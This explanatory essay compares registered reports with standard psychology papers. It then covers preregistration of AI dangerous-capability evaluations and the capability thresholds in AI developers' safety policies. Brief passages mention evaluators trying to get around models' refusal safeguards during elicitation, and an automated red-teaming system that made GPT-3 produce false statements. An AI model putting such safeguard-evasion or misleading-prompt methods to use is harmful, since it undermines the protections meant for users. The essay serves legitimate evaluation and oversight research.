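The assumption about power matters more. A study has 90% power only for the effect size its authors planned for. The first draft of the invented study of music and memory, for example, would have had only about 50% power if the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations. *Nature Human Behaviour* tries to prevent such shortfalls by requiring 95% power for the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect, as Scheel and colleagues noted in their 2020 article on hypothesis testing.

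| Actual power | Base rate implied by 44% positive | Base rate implied by 50% positive (direct replications excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 43% | 50% |
| 90% | 46% | 53% |
| 80% | 52% | 60% |
| 50% | 87% | 100% |

In the bottom row, most of the failed predictions are true, but the studies missed the effects. A low positive rate therefore does not prove that psychologists' ideas are mostly wrong. Experiments that go wrong lower the positive rate in the same way as low power. However, low power cannot explain the gap between the formats, because registered reports probably have higher power than standard papers.

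A base rate of 46% is also not low for psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, tried to replicate 100 published psychology effects and succeeded with 39%, as O'Mahony recounts. Estimates based on that project put the base rate at about 20% in cognitive psychology and 9% in social psychology. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* considers a more optimistic model, in which half of all tested effects are real and studies have 50% power. In that model, 91% of significant findings are true, but only 58% would replicate by the Open Science Collaboration's method.

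All these estimates depend on assumptions about power and bias. But if any estimate is roughly right, the hypotheses in registered reports are not unusually implausible.

### Publication bias on its own

Suppose that researchers run the same studies in both formats, and that standard papers differ only because negative results go unpublished. Of 1,000 studies, 440 would be positive and 560 negative. If all the positive studies were published, only about 18 of the negative ones could be published without the positive rate falling below 96%. A negative study would then be about one-thirtieth as likely to be published as a positive one.

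That estimate is rough because the standard sample contained only six negative papers. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about one-twelfth to one-eightieth. The same calculation gives much weaker suppression in comparisons of papers from the same journals:

| Comparison | Positive, registered | Positive, other papers | Negative study's chance of publication, relative to a positive one |
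|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | 3% |
| Psychology and related fields, O’Mahony | 46% | 78% | 24% |
| Parapsychology, Wiseman and colleagues | 8.4% | 28.4% | 23% |
| Parapsychology registry, Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 46.6% | 22% |

O'Mahony's rates are averages of the share of hypotheses supported within each paper, so the figure of one quarter is only an analogy. The calculation treats each hypothesis as if it could go unpublished on its own, but journals accept or reject whole papers. It also counts hypotheses with unclear support as negative. Leaving those out lowers the figure from about a quarter to a fifth.

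Papers with both supported and unsupported hypotheses may explain some of the difference between one-thirtieth and one quarter. O'Mahony cites Vasilev's 2013 study of European psychology journals, in which 95.4% of articles supported at least one hypothesis but only 73% supported all of them. Editors may accept a paper with failed predictions if another prediction was supported. If the paper presents the successful prediction first, a count based only on each paper's first hypothesis will miss the failures.

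Researchers have measured publication bias directly in medicine. According to figures in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, negative antidepressant trials were about half as likely to be published as positive ones. Bias of that strength would raise a positive rate of 44% to about 62%, and one of 46% to about 63%. This would explain roughly a third of the 52-point gap in the first psychology comparison and just over half of the 32-point gap in the matched one. Psychologists may suppress more negative results than drug companies do, because an unpublished laboratory experiment leaves fewer traces than a clinical trial.

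If publication bias were the main cause, preregistration without a promise to publish should make little difference to how often hypotheses are confirmed. Van den Akker and colleagues found this in *Preregistration in practice*, though their result also fits the view that preregistered plans are too loose to restrain p-hacking. But Wiseman and Watt describe another comparison, using papers from the same journal issues, that found significant effects in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of the others.

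### Adding p-hacking and HARKing

P-hacking could explain much of the drop that publication bias does not. If journals suppress null results only as strongly as in the antidepressant trials, about 63% of hypotheses would need support before journals made their decisions for 78% of published hypotheses to have it. Assuming 90% power in both formats, p-hacking could raise the share from 46% to 63% if it raised the false positive rate from 5% to 39%. That would be a large increase, but in simulations by Simmons and colleagues, four practices combined raised the rate to 60.7%.

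The same two causes could not produce a 96% positive rate, because about 94% of false hypotheses would have to yield positive results, far more than in the worst simulated case. Either publication bias is much stronger in psychology, authors also drop and rewrite hypotheses, or the 96% comes partly from how the team sampled standard papers.

HARKing has no such limit, because an author can replace any failed prediction with one that fits the data. Authors would have to turn 52 of every 56 failed hypotheses (93%) into successes to produce the first gap by themselves, and 59% to produce the matched gap.

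Surveys suggest that researchers do this, but do not show how often. O’Mahony cites one by John and colleagues (2012), in which almost 46% of respondents admitted to reporting only studies that "worked" and 27% admitted to having reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it. The 27% includes anyone who had done so even once. Fiedler and Schwarz later criticised the survey and found lower rates when they separated whether researchers had ever done such things from how often they did them.

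Dissertations provide better evidence because researchers can compare them with the published articles based on them. Replication Index's *Estimating Power, Publication Bias, and the False Discovery Risk of Psychological Science* (2025) cites research showing that these articles have higher success rates than the dissertations themselves. Riskier hypotheses cannot easily explain this, since both come from the same research. Authors may have a good reason to cut some failed tests, such as a faulty measure, but cutting them still raises the success rate.

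### Riskier hypotheses and doubtful authors

Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that researchers might use registered reports to test riskier hypotheses, because they know the journal will publish the study either way. This would make sense, since guaranteed publication helps a researcher more when a positive result is less likely.

Riskier hypotheses in registered reports could explain the whole matched gap only under generous assumptions. If both formats had 90% statistical power and no bias, about 86% of the hypotheses in standard papers would have to be true, compared with 48% in registered reports. Researchers would have to be remarkably good at predicting which of their hypotheses were true. Standard papers would also need at least 78% power even if all their hypotheses were true, and few people who have studied statistical power in psychology think it is that high.

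This explanation is weakest in parapsychology, where the hypotheses are probably false in both formats. Yet the implied suppression there was 23%, almost the same as the 24% in O'Mahony's matched sample. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it shows that a gap of this relative size can arise in a field where the plausibility of the hypotheses hardly varies.

Reviewers rated registered reports and standard articles as similarly novel, as *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* also notes. This suggests that registered reports are not full of bold new ideas. However, a hypothesis can be doubtful without being new, for instance when someone retests a famous finding that many psychologists no longer believe.

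Some authors may choose registered reports because they expect a null result. This would lower the positive rate only if they predicted an effect in the paper while privately doubting it. Under the coding rules that Scheel and colleagues used, a study that predicts no effect and finds none counts as positive. The explanation therefore applies best to sceptics who replicate other people's work and adopt the original prediction as their own.

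The data limit how much of the drop such replications can explain. Excluding direct replications changed the registered reports' rate in the first comparison by only six points. In O'Mahony's sample, 28% of registered reports contained a direct replication. Even if those papers had supported none of their hypotheses, the rest would have needed to support only about 64% of theirs on average to produce the overall 46%. That 64% is 14 points below the rate for standard papers. The true difference is probably larger, because some replications succeed.

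Hypotheses in original research also fail often in registered reports. Allen and Mehler found that the data did not support 54.5% of them. Sceptics may have written some of those papers too, but most researchers do not design a new study around an idea they expect to be wrong.

Authors' choices could also raise the positive rate. Schäfer and Schwarz note that preregistered studies are more common in highly ranked journals, which may favour well-established experimental methods that produce larger effects. But they also suggest that researchers may preregister when they expect a small effect and want to be sure of publication. The direction of the bias is unknown, so accounting for self-selection could either shrink or widen the gap.

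### Careful authors

Registered reports may also attract researchers who would not have p-hacked anyway. P-hacking in other researchers' papers would then explain the gap, but the format would have done little to reduce it. Chambers and Tzavella raise this possibility and suggest comparing registered reports and standard papers by the same authors for signs of biased reporting. If the authors' carefulness explains the gap, their standard papers should also contain many failed predictions.

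Evidence that registered reports are more careful does not establish why they confirm fewer hypotheses. Chambers and Tzavella cite a study of 35 psychology registered reports with open data and code, in which other researchers could reproduce the results of 57% from the authors' own data, compared with 31% in an earlier study of regular articles. Journals often have stricter rules on data and code for registered reports, but careful researchers may also be more willing to submit them.

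Psychologists might p-hack because they are unwilling to give up their ideas, or because they need positive results to publish. In registered reports, where publication doesn't depend on the results, they report that their hypotheses failed more than half the time. Haeffel goes further and concludes from this that psychologists will accept being wrong if they can publish anyway.

Haeffel's view is plausible, but it assumes that the failed ideas belonged to the people who tested them. A sceptic who fails to replicate a rival's finding has not given up an idea of their own. The failures in original research fit his view better, though researchers who are unusually attached to their theories may avoid registered reports.

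### Loosely stated theories

Haeffel argues that psychology has a high rate of positive findings because its theories are often too vague to be proven wrong and many studies do not test a theory at all. Haeffel cites a review of articles published in *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2019, in which only 15% explicitly tested predictions derived from a theory. On this view, even if every published result were replicable, the field would have reliable but unconnected findings.

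Haeffel gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when more than 30 prominent researchers warned of a potentially severe and lasting rise in mental illness. A task force of the *Lancet* COVID-19 Commission later reviewed almost 1,000 studies and found that distress rose early in the pandemic but had mostly returned to earlier levels by mid-2020. One poor forecast about an unprecedented event is weak evidence against a whole field, but it illustrates why a long record of confirmed hypotheses may be a bad guide to what psychologists can predict.

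In a related argument, Scheel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that testing a theory statistically requires assumptions about what its concepts mean, how to measure them and when the theory applies. To test whether social exclusion makes people more sensitive to pain, for example, a researcher must assume that the experiment makes participants feel excluded and does not affect their pain in some other way. If the prediction fails, either the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong. The estimate that 46% of registered hypotheses are true therefore applies to specific predictions, and is much weaker evidence about the theories behind them.

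Scheel (2022) later examined the claims in registered reports. According to O'Mahony, many were so unclear that Scheel could not work out how the authors had tested them, and their wording often changed within the same article. The authors said they had evidence bearing on their hypotheses, but readers usually could not verify this. If so, some of the 44% reflects the authors' judgments about claims that no result could clearly have contradicted.

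Vagueness alone cannot explain the gap if it is equally common in both formats. O'Mahony found almost no difference between the formats in how easily readers could identify hypotheses, although a hypothesis can be easy to identify and still be vague. But vagueness strengthens the other causes, because authors without in-principle acceptance have more reason to interpret a vague prediction generously.

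Haeffel recommends making registered reports the default, so that "theories can lose while researchers continue to win". Haeffel thinks a good theory is just a specific guess that could be wrong, and worries that elaborate methods for building theories will discourage people from making such guesses. Scheel and colleagues instead want psychologists to test fewer hypotheses for now and spend more time describing behaviour and improving their measures. Scheel's later findings support Scheel and colleagues' approach, because peer review before data collection has evidently not been enough to make authors' claims precise.

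### Studies that could identify the cause

Authors chose the format in all of these comparisons. Matching papers by journal and topic removes some differences between them, but not differences in how plausible the hypotheses or how careful the authors were. Wiseman and Watt add that their registered and unregistered studies might differ in power, quality and opportunities for fraud, and call their findings "indicative rather than definitive".

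A randomised trial would remove these differences on average. In 2022, Chambers and Tzavella listed such a trial among the big open questions, and the Center for Open Science set out its plan for one. Researchers would describe a study they wanted to run, then learn whether to submit it as a registered report or a standard paper. If each study contributed one main hypothesis, a trial would need about 45 studies in each group to detect a gap as large as O'Mahony's with 90% power. It would need about 170 in each group if the format caused only half of that gap.

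The trial would have to follow every study, including those that authors abandoned. A difference between the two groups' finished studies, published or not, would show how the format affects the way researchers conduct and analyze their work. Any further difference among the published studies would come from publication bias. If the organizers looked only at published papers, they could not separate these two effects.

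A larger trial could test the parts of the format separately. Some authors would have a reviewed plan but no promise of publication, some a promise but no fixed plan, and others both or neither. If the promise alone lowered the rate of positive findings, journals might get much of the benefit without months of Stage 1 review.

Cheaper studies could rule out particular explanations. Researchers could compare an author's standard papers from before and after their first registered report, though authors may also become more careful with age. To test whether registered reports contain riskier predictions, researchers could ask experts to judge how likely each hypothesis was without seeing the result. HARKing could undermine this test, because in a standard paper the experts might be rating a hypothesis that the authors wrote after seeing the data.

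Funders could help by requiring registered reports instead of leaving the choice to authors. Chambers and Tzavella note that the Templeton World Charity Foundation already does this in some of its funding schemes. Researchers can still decide not to apply, so a requirement is weaker than random assignment. But if a funder introduced a requirement partway through an existing scheme, researchers could compare similar projects from before and after the change.

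## Plans registered before AI evaluations are run, 2024 to 2026

Some AI researchers have begun to preregister the tests that companies and governments use to judge whether a new model is dangerous. Their plans don't come with the promise to publish that a registered report does. In psychology, plans without that promise seem to lower the rate of positive results much less than registered reports do, and researchers often leave choices open or depart from the plan without saying so. AI evaluators could do the same, and they can repeat a test far more cheaply than psychologists can.

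An AI risk evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it on its own. Evaluators check, for example, whether a model can break into a computer system, give useful advice on making a biological weapon, or carry out long tasks without human help. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations also test some of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for more rigorous outside assessments of the leading companies. Outside evaluators often work under time pressure because the company is about to release the model.

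Evaluators can score the same results in many ways, and one who chooses a method after seeing the results can make a model look harmless or alarming. Suppose a model answers 35 of 100 questions about pathogens correctly, gets 35 wrong and refuses to answer the other 30. Its score is 35% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how they are counted. A model that solves a hacking task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, but almost no chance of solving it in most of them. Each of these measures is reasonable for some purpose.

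Psychologists usually hope for a positive result, but a company testing its model for dangerous abilities has reason to hope for a negative one. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) note in *PREP-Eval* that developers can also report only the tests on which their models look good. They examined recent system cards (the reports companies publish about new models) from some of the largest developers, and found very little information about why the companies had picked particular tests or whether they had run others without reporting them.

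### Draft reports at the UK AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), a UK government body that tests advanced models, was already preregistering its evaluations in 2024. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), staff wrote, reviewed and approved the experiments and a draft report of the results before setting up a model for testing.

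The preregistration covered the background to the evaluation, including how the ability under test could lead to real harm. It also covered the tasks, the people or models to use for comparison, the scoring and the analysis. It ended with the general form of the results, including the headline statements staff expected to make.

A team that drafts its results tables before running an evaluation will find it harder to drop a comparison that turns out awkwardly. But staff may become attached to the result they expected, which could affect how they judge open-ended answers.

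The institute prepared everything in advance mainly for speed. Its quickest automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting, and extensive expert testing could take several weeks. Preparing in advance gave research directors and outside advisers time to object while staff could still change the design. The institute did not list preventing selective reporting among its aims or mention filing the plans in a public registry. Its practice therefore resembled Stage 1 review, but outsiders had no way to compare the plan with the final report.

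It is unclear whether the institute still works this way, but the idea appears in guidance published since the change of name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes preregistration as best practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and defines it in almost exactly the institute's words. However, the definition is in the glossary, and the guidance's step-by-step instructions do not include preregistration.

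### Why the final prompts stay open

The UK institute left the final prompts, settings and software tools out of its preregistrations because staff could choose them only after they had access to the model. Choosing them is part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Staff might reword the instructions, give the model internet access, train it on similar questions or try to get around the safeguards that make it refuse. They could also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

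The institute preregistered guidelines for elicitation instead of exact prompts, because a prompt that worked well on last year's model may work badly on a new one. If evaluators had to use it anyway, they might report that a dangerous model was safe.

Tuning prompts can also bias the reported score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt it gets. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best prompt will score about 59% on average and the worst about 41%. Reporting only the best or worst score would therefore overstate or understate the model's ability by about nine percentage points on average.

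The usual solution is to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. On new questions, the winning prompt would again score about 50% on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. It calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

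Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator with 200 questions keeps 50 for the final test, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 points for all 200. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and someone with thousands of questions could set aside many more.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence that a written plan helps people keep tuning and testing apart. The evidence comes from interviews with machine-learning researchers who had used a preregistration template in a prediction exercise. Without the plan, several of them might have reported biased estimates of how well their models would do on new data.

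Using separate questions for tuning and testing does not show whether the evaluator tried hard enough to find a good prompt. A team that tests three poor prompts and then stops can report an unbiased score for those prompts while greatly underestimating the model's ability. A plan could guard against this by setting the amount of effort in advance instead of the prompt's wording. For example, a team could commit to trying at least 50 prompts, spending a set number of hours on tools, and using whichever combination scores highest on the tuning questions. It could then register the winning prompt before opening the final test.

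### PREP-Eval from first goals to final report

Carro and colleagues describe a six-phase procedure for planning and reporting an evaluation, intended mainly for small and medium-sized teams. One of their examples is a 2023 experiment in which Casper and colleagues built an automated system to find prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. Casper's team had not publicly registered a plan, so Carro's team reconstructed what one might have contained.

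In the first phase, evaluators write down why they are doing the evaluation, what would count as success, and what resources and constraints they have. In the reconstruction, the goal was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%, using a reasonably varied set of prompts.

In the second phase, design, evaluators choose a method, justify the choice and specify how they will analyze the data. For GPT-3, people would label 20,000 statements as true, false or neither, and the team would use the labels to train a classifier to sort statements into these categories. The classifier would then help train a generator of misleading prompts, and people would check a sample of the results.

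In the third phase of PREP-Eval, evaluators turn their earlier work into a project plan and ask colleagues to comment on it. At step 3.2, they remove sensitive details and register everything written so far in a time-stamped repository. The plan can be public, private, or visible only to selected outsiders such as a review board. Carro and colleagues hope that feedback at this point will discourage people from registering evaluations they have already run, because they might have to change the design. Reviewers of registered reports provide a similar safeguard, but evaluators using PREP-Eval do not have to act on the feedback unless an oversight body or auditor requires them to.

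The fourth phase is data collection, which can start with a pilot. If the pilot exposes a problem, evaluators may change the procedure as long as they record the changes. They analyze the data in the fifth phase and draw conclusions in the sixth. At step 6.4 they complete the registration by uploading the final report and explaining every departure from the plan.

In the GPT-3 experiment, 74% of the statements that the misleading prompts produced were false, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts. The true rate for misleading prompts could be below the 70% target, because the experiment used only 100 of them and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%. Without a registered plan, readers also cannot check whether the researchers set the target before seeing the result.

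The weakest part of PREP-Eval is the start of the fifth phase, when evaluators explore the data before running the planned analysis and may then revise the analysis or the rules for excluding data. A psychologist who wanted to p-hack would make changes at the same point. Carro and colleagues allow these changes because evaluators must document them, but Claesen and colleagues found that psychologists have often left such changes undisclosed.

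Carro and colleagues respond to the common complaints that preregistration takes too much work and prevents exploration. They argue that planning costs less than running an expensive test and then finding too few data for the analysis, and that evaluators can still explore freely if they say which decisions they made after registering the plan.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that PREP-Eval may be counterproductive for evaluations on very short timelines, which is a serious limitation when a company wants to release a model within weeks. The UK institute finished its plan before deadline pressure began, and a team could do the same with PREP-Eval if it knew roughly what it would test. Carro and colleagues consider the procedure less suitable for uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model improves people's performance compared with ordinary tools. Psychologists and other social scientists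 already have methods for experiments on people. PREP-Eval also does not cover how to use the results to decide whether to release a model.

### Experiments with AI agents

Other researchers study AI agents, models that take actions on a user's behalf, much as psychologists study people. They might have agents play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that these experiments need preregistration even more than experiments on people do, because researchers can run another version of the experiment in seconds for pennies.

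To show how much a researcher's choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. For example, people guessing how many sweets are in a jar will usually guess higher if they have just seen the number 1,000 than if they have just seen 10. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment with different models, instructions, questions, starting numbers and rules for handling outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the models' estimates moved away from the starting number. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as evidence that the finding was robust.

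Even if the choices had no effect, the most extreme of the 2,430 results would differ somewhat by chance, so the full range exaggerates how much the choices matter. The range does show that researchers could easily find a version they like, but not how often they search for one.

Vaccaro's template asks researchers to fix the following before they collect data:

| Item | What the researcher registers |
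|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and, for a model accessed online, the date of access |
| Settings | Temperature, random seeds, and limits on time, text length and retries |
| Prompts | The complete wording, including any examples given to the model |
| Grader | The version and instructions of any AI model that scores the answers |
| Exclusions | How to treat refusals and unusable answers |
| Analysis | Main outcome, statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |

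The exact model version matters because a company can change a model without changing its name. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development, and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. Without this disclosure, someone could try 15 prompts, register the one that worked, and truthfully report that they followed their plan. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can still lie about what they tried.

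The grader needs to be checked for accuracy as well as set in advance. Casper's team also tried training their classifier on labels from ChatGPT instead of people. This version classified the statements produced by the misleading prompts as false 76% of the time, but they had no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or looked like nonsense computer code. Registering this grader in advance would not have made it any better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare an AI grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

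Vaccaro's requirement to fix the exact prompts conflicts with the UK institute's practice, but the two have different aims. In an experiment on anchoring, the prompt is part of what the researcher is testing, just as the wording of a question is in a survey. In a test of dangerous abilities, evaluators use the prompt to find out the most a model can do. Vaccaro also allows plans in stages, with rules for what happens next. For example, if a model gets fewer than 20% of the questions right in a pilot, the researcher might add a specified amount of background text to the prompt. Evaluators could write similar rules for elicitation.

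Horton and colleagues (2023) make the opposite argument about cost. When an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" from preregistering it. They argue that anyone who doubts the result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also lets researchers repeat an experiment until they get the result they want. Another suggestion is that researchers just publish their code, but the final code does not show the versions they abandoned. Rerunning the experiment with other prompts and models could show that a result is fragile, though Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers would do this.

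Vaccaro's argument is even stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, because outsiders often cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model. Evaluators may also keep the questions secret because they contain hazardous information.

A single registered version is only one of thousands a researcher could have chosen. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results, then reporting every result. This would take advantage of the low cost of AI experiments, since few psychologists could afford to run 50 versions of the same study.

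Vaccaro is too optimistic about the evidence from psychology, citing three comparisons as early signs that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with standard papers, so their result does not show what a plan does without a promise to publish. Van den Akker and colleagues found no significant difference in positive results or effect sizes. Schäfer and Schwarz did find much smaller effects in preregistered articles, but some of those articles were registered reports. Carro and colleagues also cite research on registered reports to support ordinary preregistration. Plans may still make AI evaluations more honest, but these comparisons are weak evidence that they do.

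### Proving that a plan came first

A registered plan is useful only if readers can be sure it existed before the results. A public registry can show this by recording when it received the file. Evaluators who cannot publish their plan, perhaps because it contains questions about pathogens, can publish a hash of it instead.

A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to write a second plan with the same hash. Outsiders cannot read the plan from its hash, but if they could guess nearly all of the text, they could test their guesses by hashing them. Evaluators should therefore add a long random code to the file before hashing it.

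Before testing, the evaluators publish the hash or send it to an independent service that records the time. When they later release the plan, anyone can recalculate its hash. If the two hashes match, the plan has not changed since the recorded time. Someone else has to record the time because people can change the clocks on their own computers. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to keep a plan in version-control software, which has this weakness unless an outside server records when the file arrived.

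A matching hash does not rule out that the evaluators had already run the test. If the developer's records show that outside evaluators received the model on 10 June, and the hash dates from 1 June, they could not have tested that model before writing the plan, though they may have tested a similar earlier version. Developers have access to their own models throughout training, so a date is much weaker evidence of when they first saw results.

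Evaluators could also hash 20 plans, wait for the results and release only the plan that fits them. A registry that showed how many plans each team had filed would expose this, unless the team also used another one. Even a single plan with a valid date may be too vague to rule anything out, and readers must still compare it with the report to see whether the evaluators followed it.

### Standards and uptake

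Organisations that write standards for AI evaluation agree more on stating a test's purpose in advance than on registering a plan. After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, listed its areas of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members agreed that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. They did not list preregistration, and described it as best practice only in the glossary of their 2026 guidance. They also had not settled how much evaluators should disclose about tests of concerning abilities, which would affect whether plans could be public.

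The 2026 guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released the draft in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the draft covers choosing objectives and tests, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. Adoption is voluntary, so evaluators would not have to follow any advice it gives on planning.

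Carro and colleagues mention two further proposals from 2025. Paskov and colleagues recommend preregistration as a gold standard for evaluations, including uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues, who developed the STREAM standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, make a similar recommendation. According to Carro and colleagues, neither team gives much detail on how to preregister an evaluation.

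Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many evaluators preregister. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of what they report, covers roughly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature setting. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers 0.0%.

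Those percentages measure how fully evaluators describe tests they have already run, not how often they preregister them. Reuel and colleagues built their records from published material and deliberately left commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. If a record contains no plan, the evaluators may never have written one, or may have kept it private, as the UK institute apparently did.

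In the survey, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, so readers can rarely check a result against another party's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences probably come from prompts and settings that a detailed plan would have recorded.

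## Decision criteria in AI developers' safety policies, 2023 to 2026

A registered test plan fixes how evaluators will run a test, but it can leave open what anyone will do about the result. Suppose evaluators register 100 hacking tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring, and a new model then solves 40. Even if they followed the plan exactly, the company can still decide afterwards that 40 is a low number. To prevent this, the company also needs to set a decision rule in advance, such as "if the model solves 30 or more tasks, we will not release it until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards".

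A journal that offers registered reports has a simple decision rule, because it publishes the study whatever the result. An AI developer tests a model to decide whether to release it, so its rule has to link different results to different actions.

### Promises of the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y"

Many AI companies have published policies built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first version in September 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

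*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a complete commitment as one in which, if a measure of risk such as a test score reaches a set level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must also reach a set level. If the developer cannot meet that second level, it pauses. The commitment is binding only if both levels are set before the test.

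### One threshold from each of three policies

Anthropic's latest policy dates from July 2026, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. All three appear to be in force in December 2026, although OpenAI said in August that it would revise its policy.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

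OpenAI runs automated tests to detect such abilities and sets a score for each test in advance, which it calls an indicative threshold. The framework does not name the cybersecurity tests or give the scores, so outsiders can't check them. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs a high score against all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

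Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress runs at twice both its expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without major help from AI, with automation a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold gain.

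No test measures these numbers directly. Someone at Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without automation, and reasonable estimates could differ widely.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development work and publishing risk reports with outside review. Anthropic presents the most demanding measures, such as protecting models from theft by top-tier states, as recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to delay development over these measures only if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with similarly capable models can make a strong case that their models are safe. In the second case, Anthropic has to match those competitors' protections.

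Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers machine-learning research. Its "critical capability levels" mark the point at which a model's research ability could make it harder for society to manage AI risks. The company tests for this with "early warning evaluations", and may also consider how much AI is speeding up its own work. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely. If it then judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold.

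Changing the threshold could be sensible, because Google DeepMind sets these alerts to go off early, and an alert that every new model triggers is no longer much use. The company could also be loosening its standard for convenience. To judge which, outsiders would need the old threshold, the score and the reasons for the change.

| | OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Anthropic, automated research | Google DeepMind, machine-learning research |
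|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test named? | No, only the types of test | No | Only as "early warning evaluations" |
| Is a score named? | OpenAI sets scores in advance but does not publish them in the framework | A cost ratio and a rate of progress, but no test score | Alert thresholds, which the company can adjust |
| Is the action named? | Halt development until suitable safeguards are specified | A list of company plans, with stronger measures depending on competitors | Reduce risk to "an acceptable level", by means the company may choose later |
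| Who may change the rule? | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice; the board can reverse the decision | The board, after consulting a trust that oversees the company | The company |

OpenAI's rule looks closest to a full if-then promise, but the word "until" weakens it considerably. The company decides which safeguards are good enough to end the halt, and it can do so after the model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind explicitly reserves the same freedom, saying it cannot always predict which protections future models will need.

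### Low scores from independent assessors

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. They also found that companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the policies are more useful for companies' internal work on risk than for holding companies to account.

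The low marks are partly due to the comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. The team also graded written policies rather than how companies behaved, and scoring a policy takes some judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% does not apply to the current version.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risk against competitors'. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must admit this publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but companies could still lower the standard step by step if each stayed just above the weakest.

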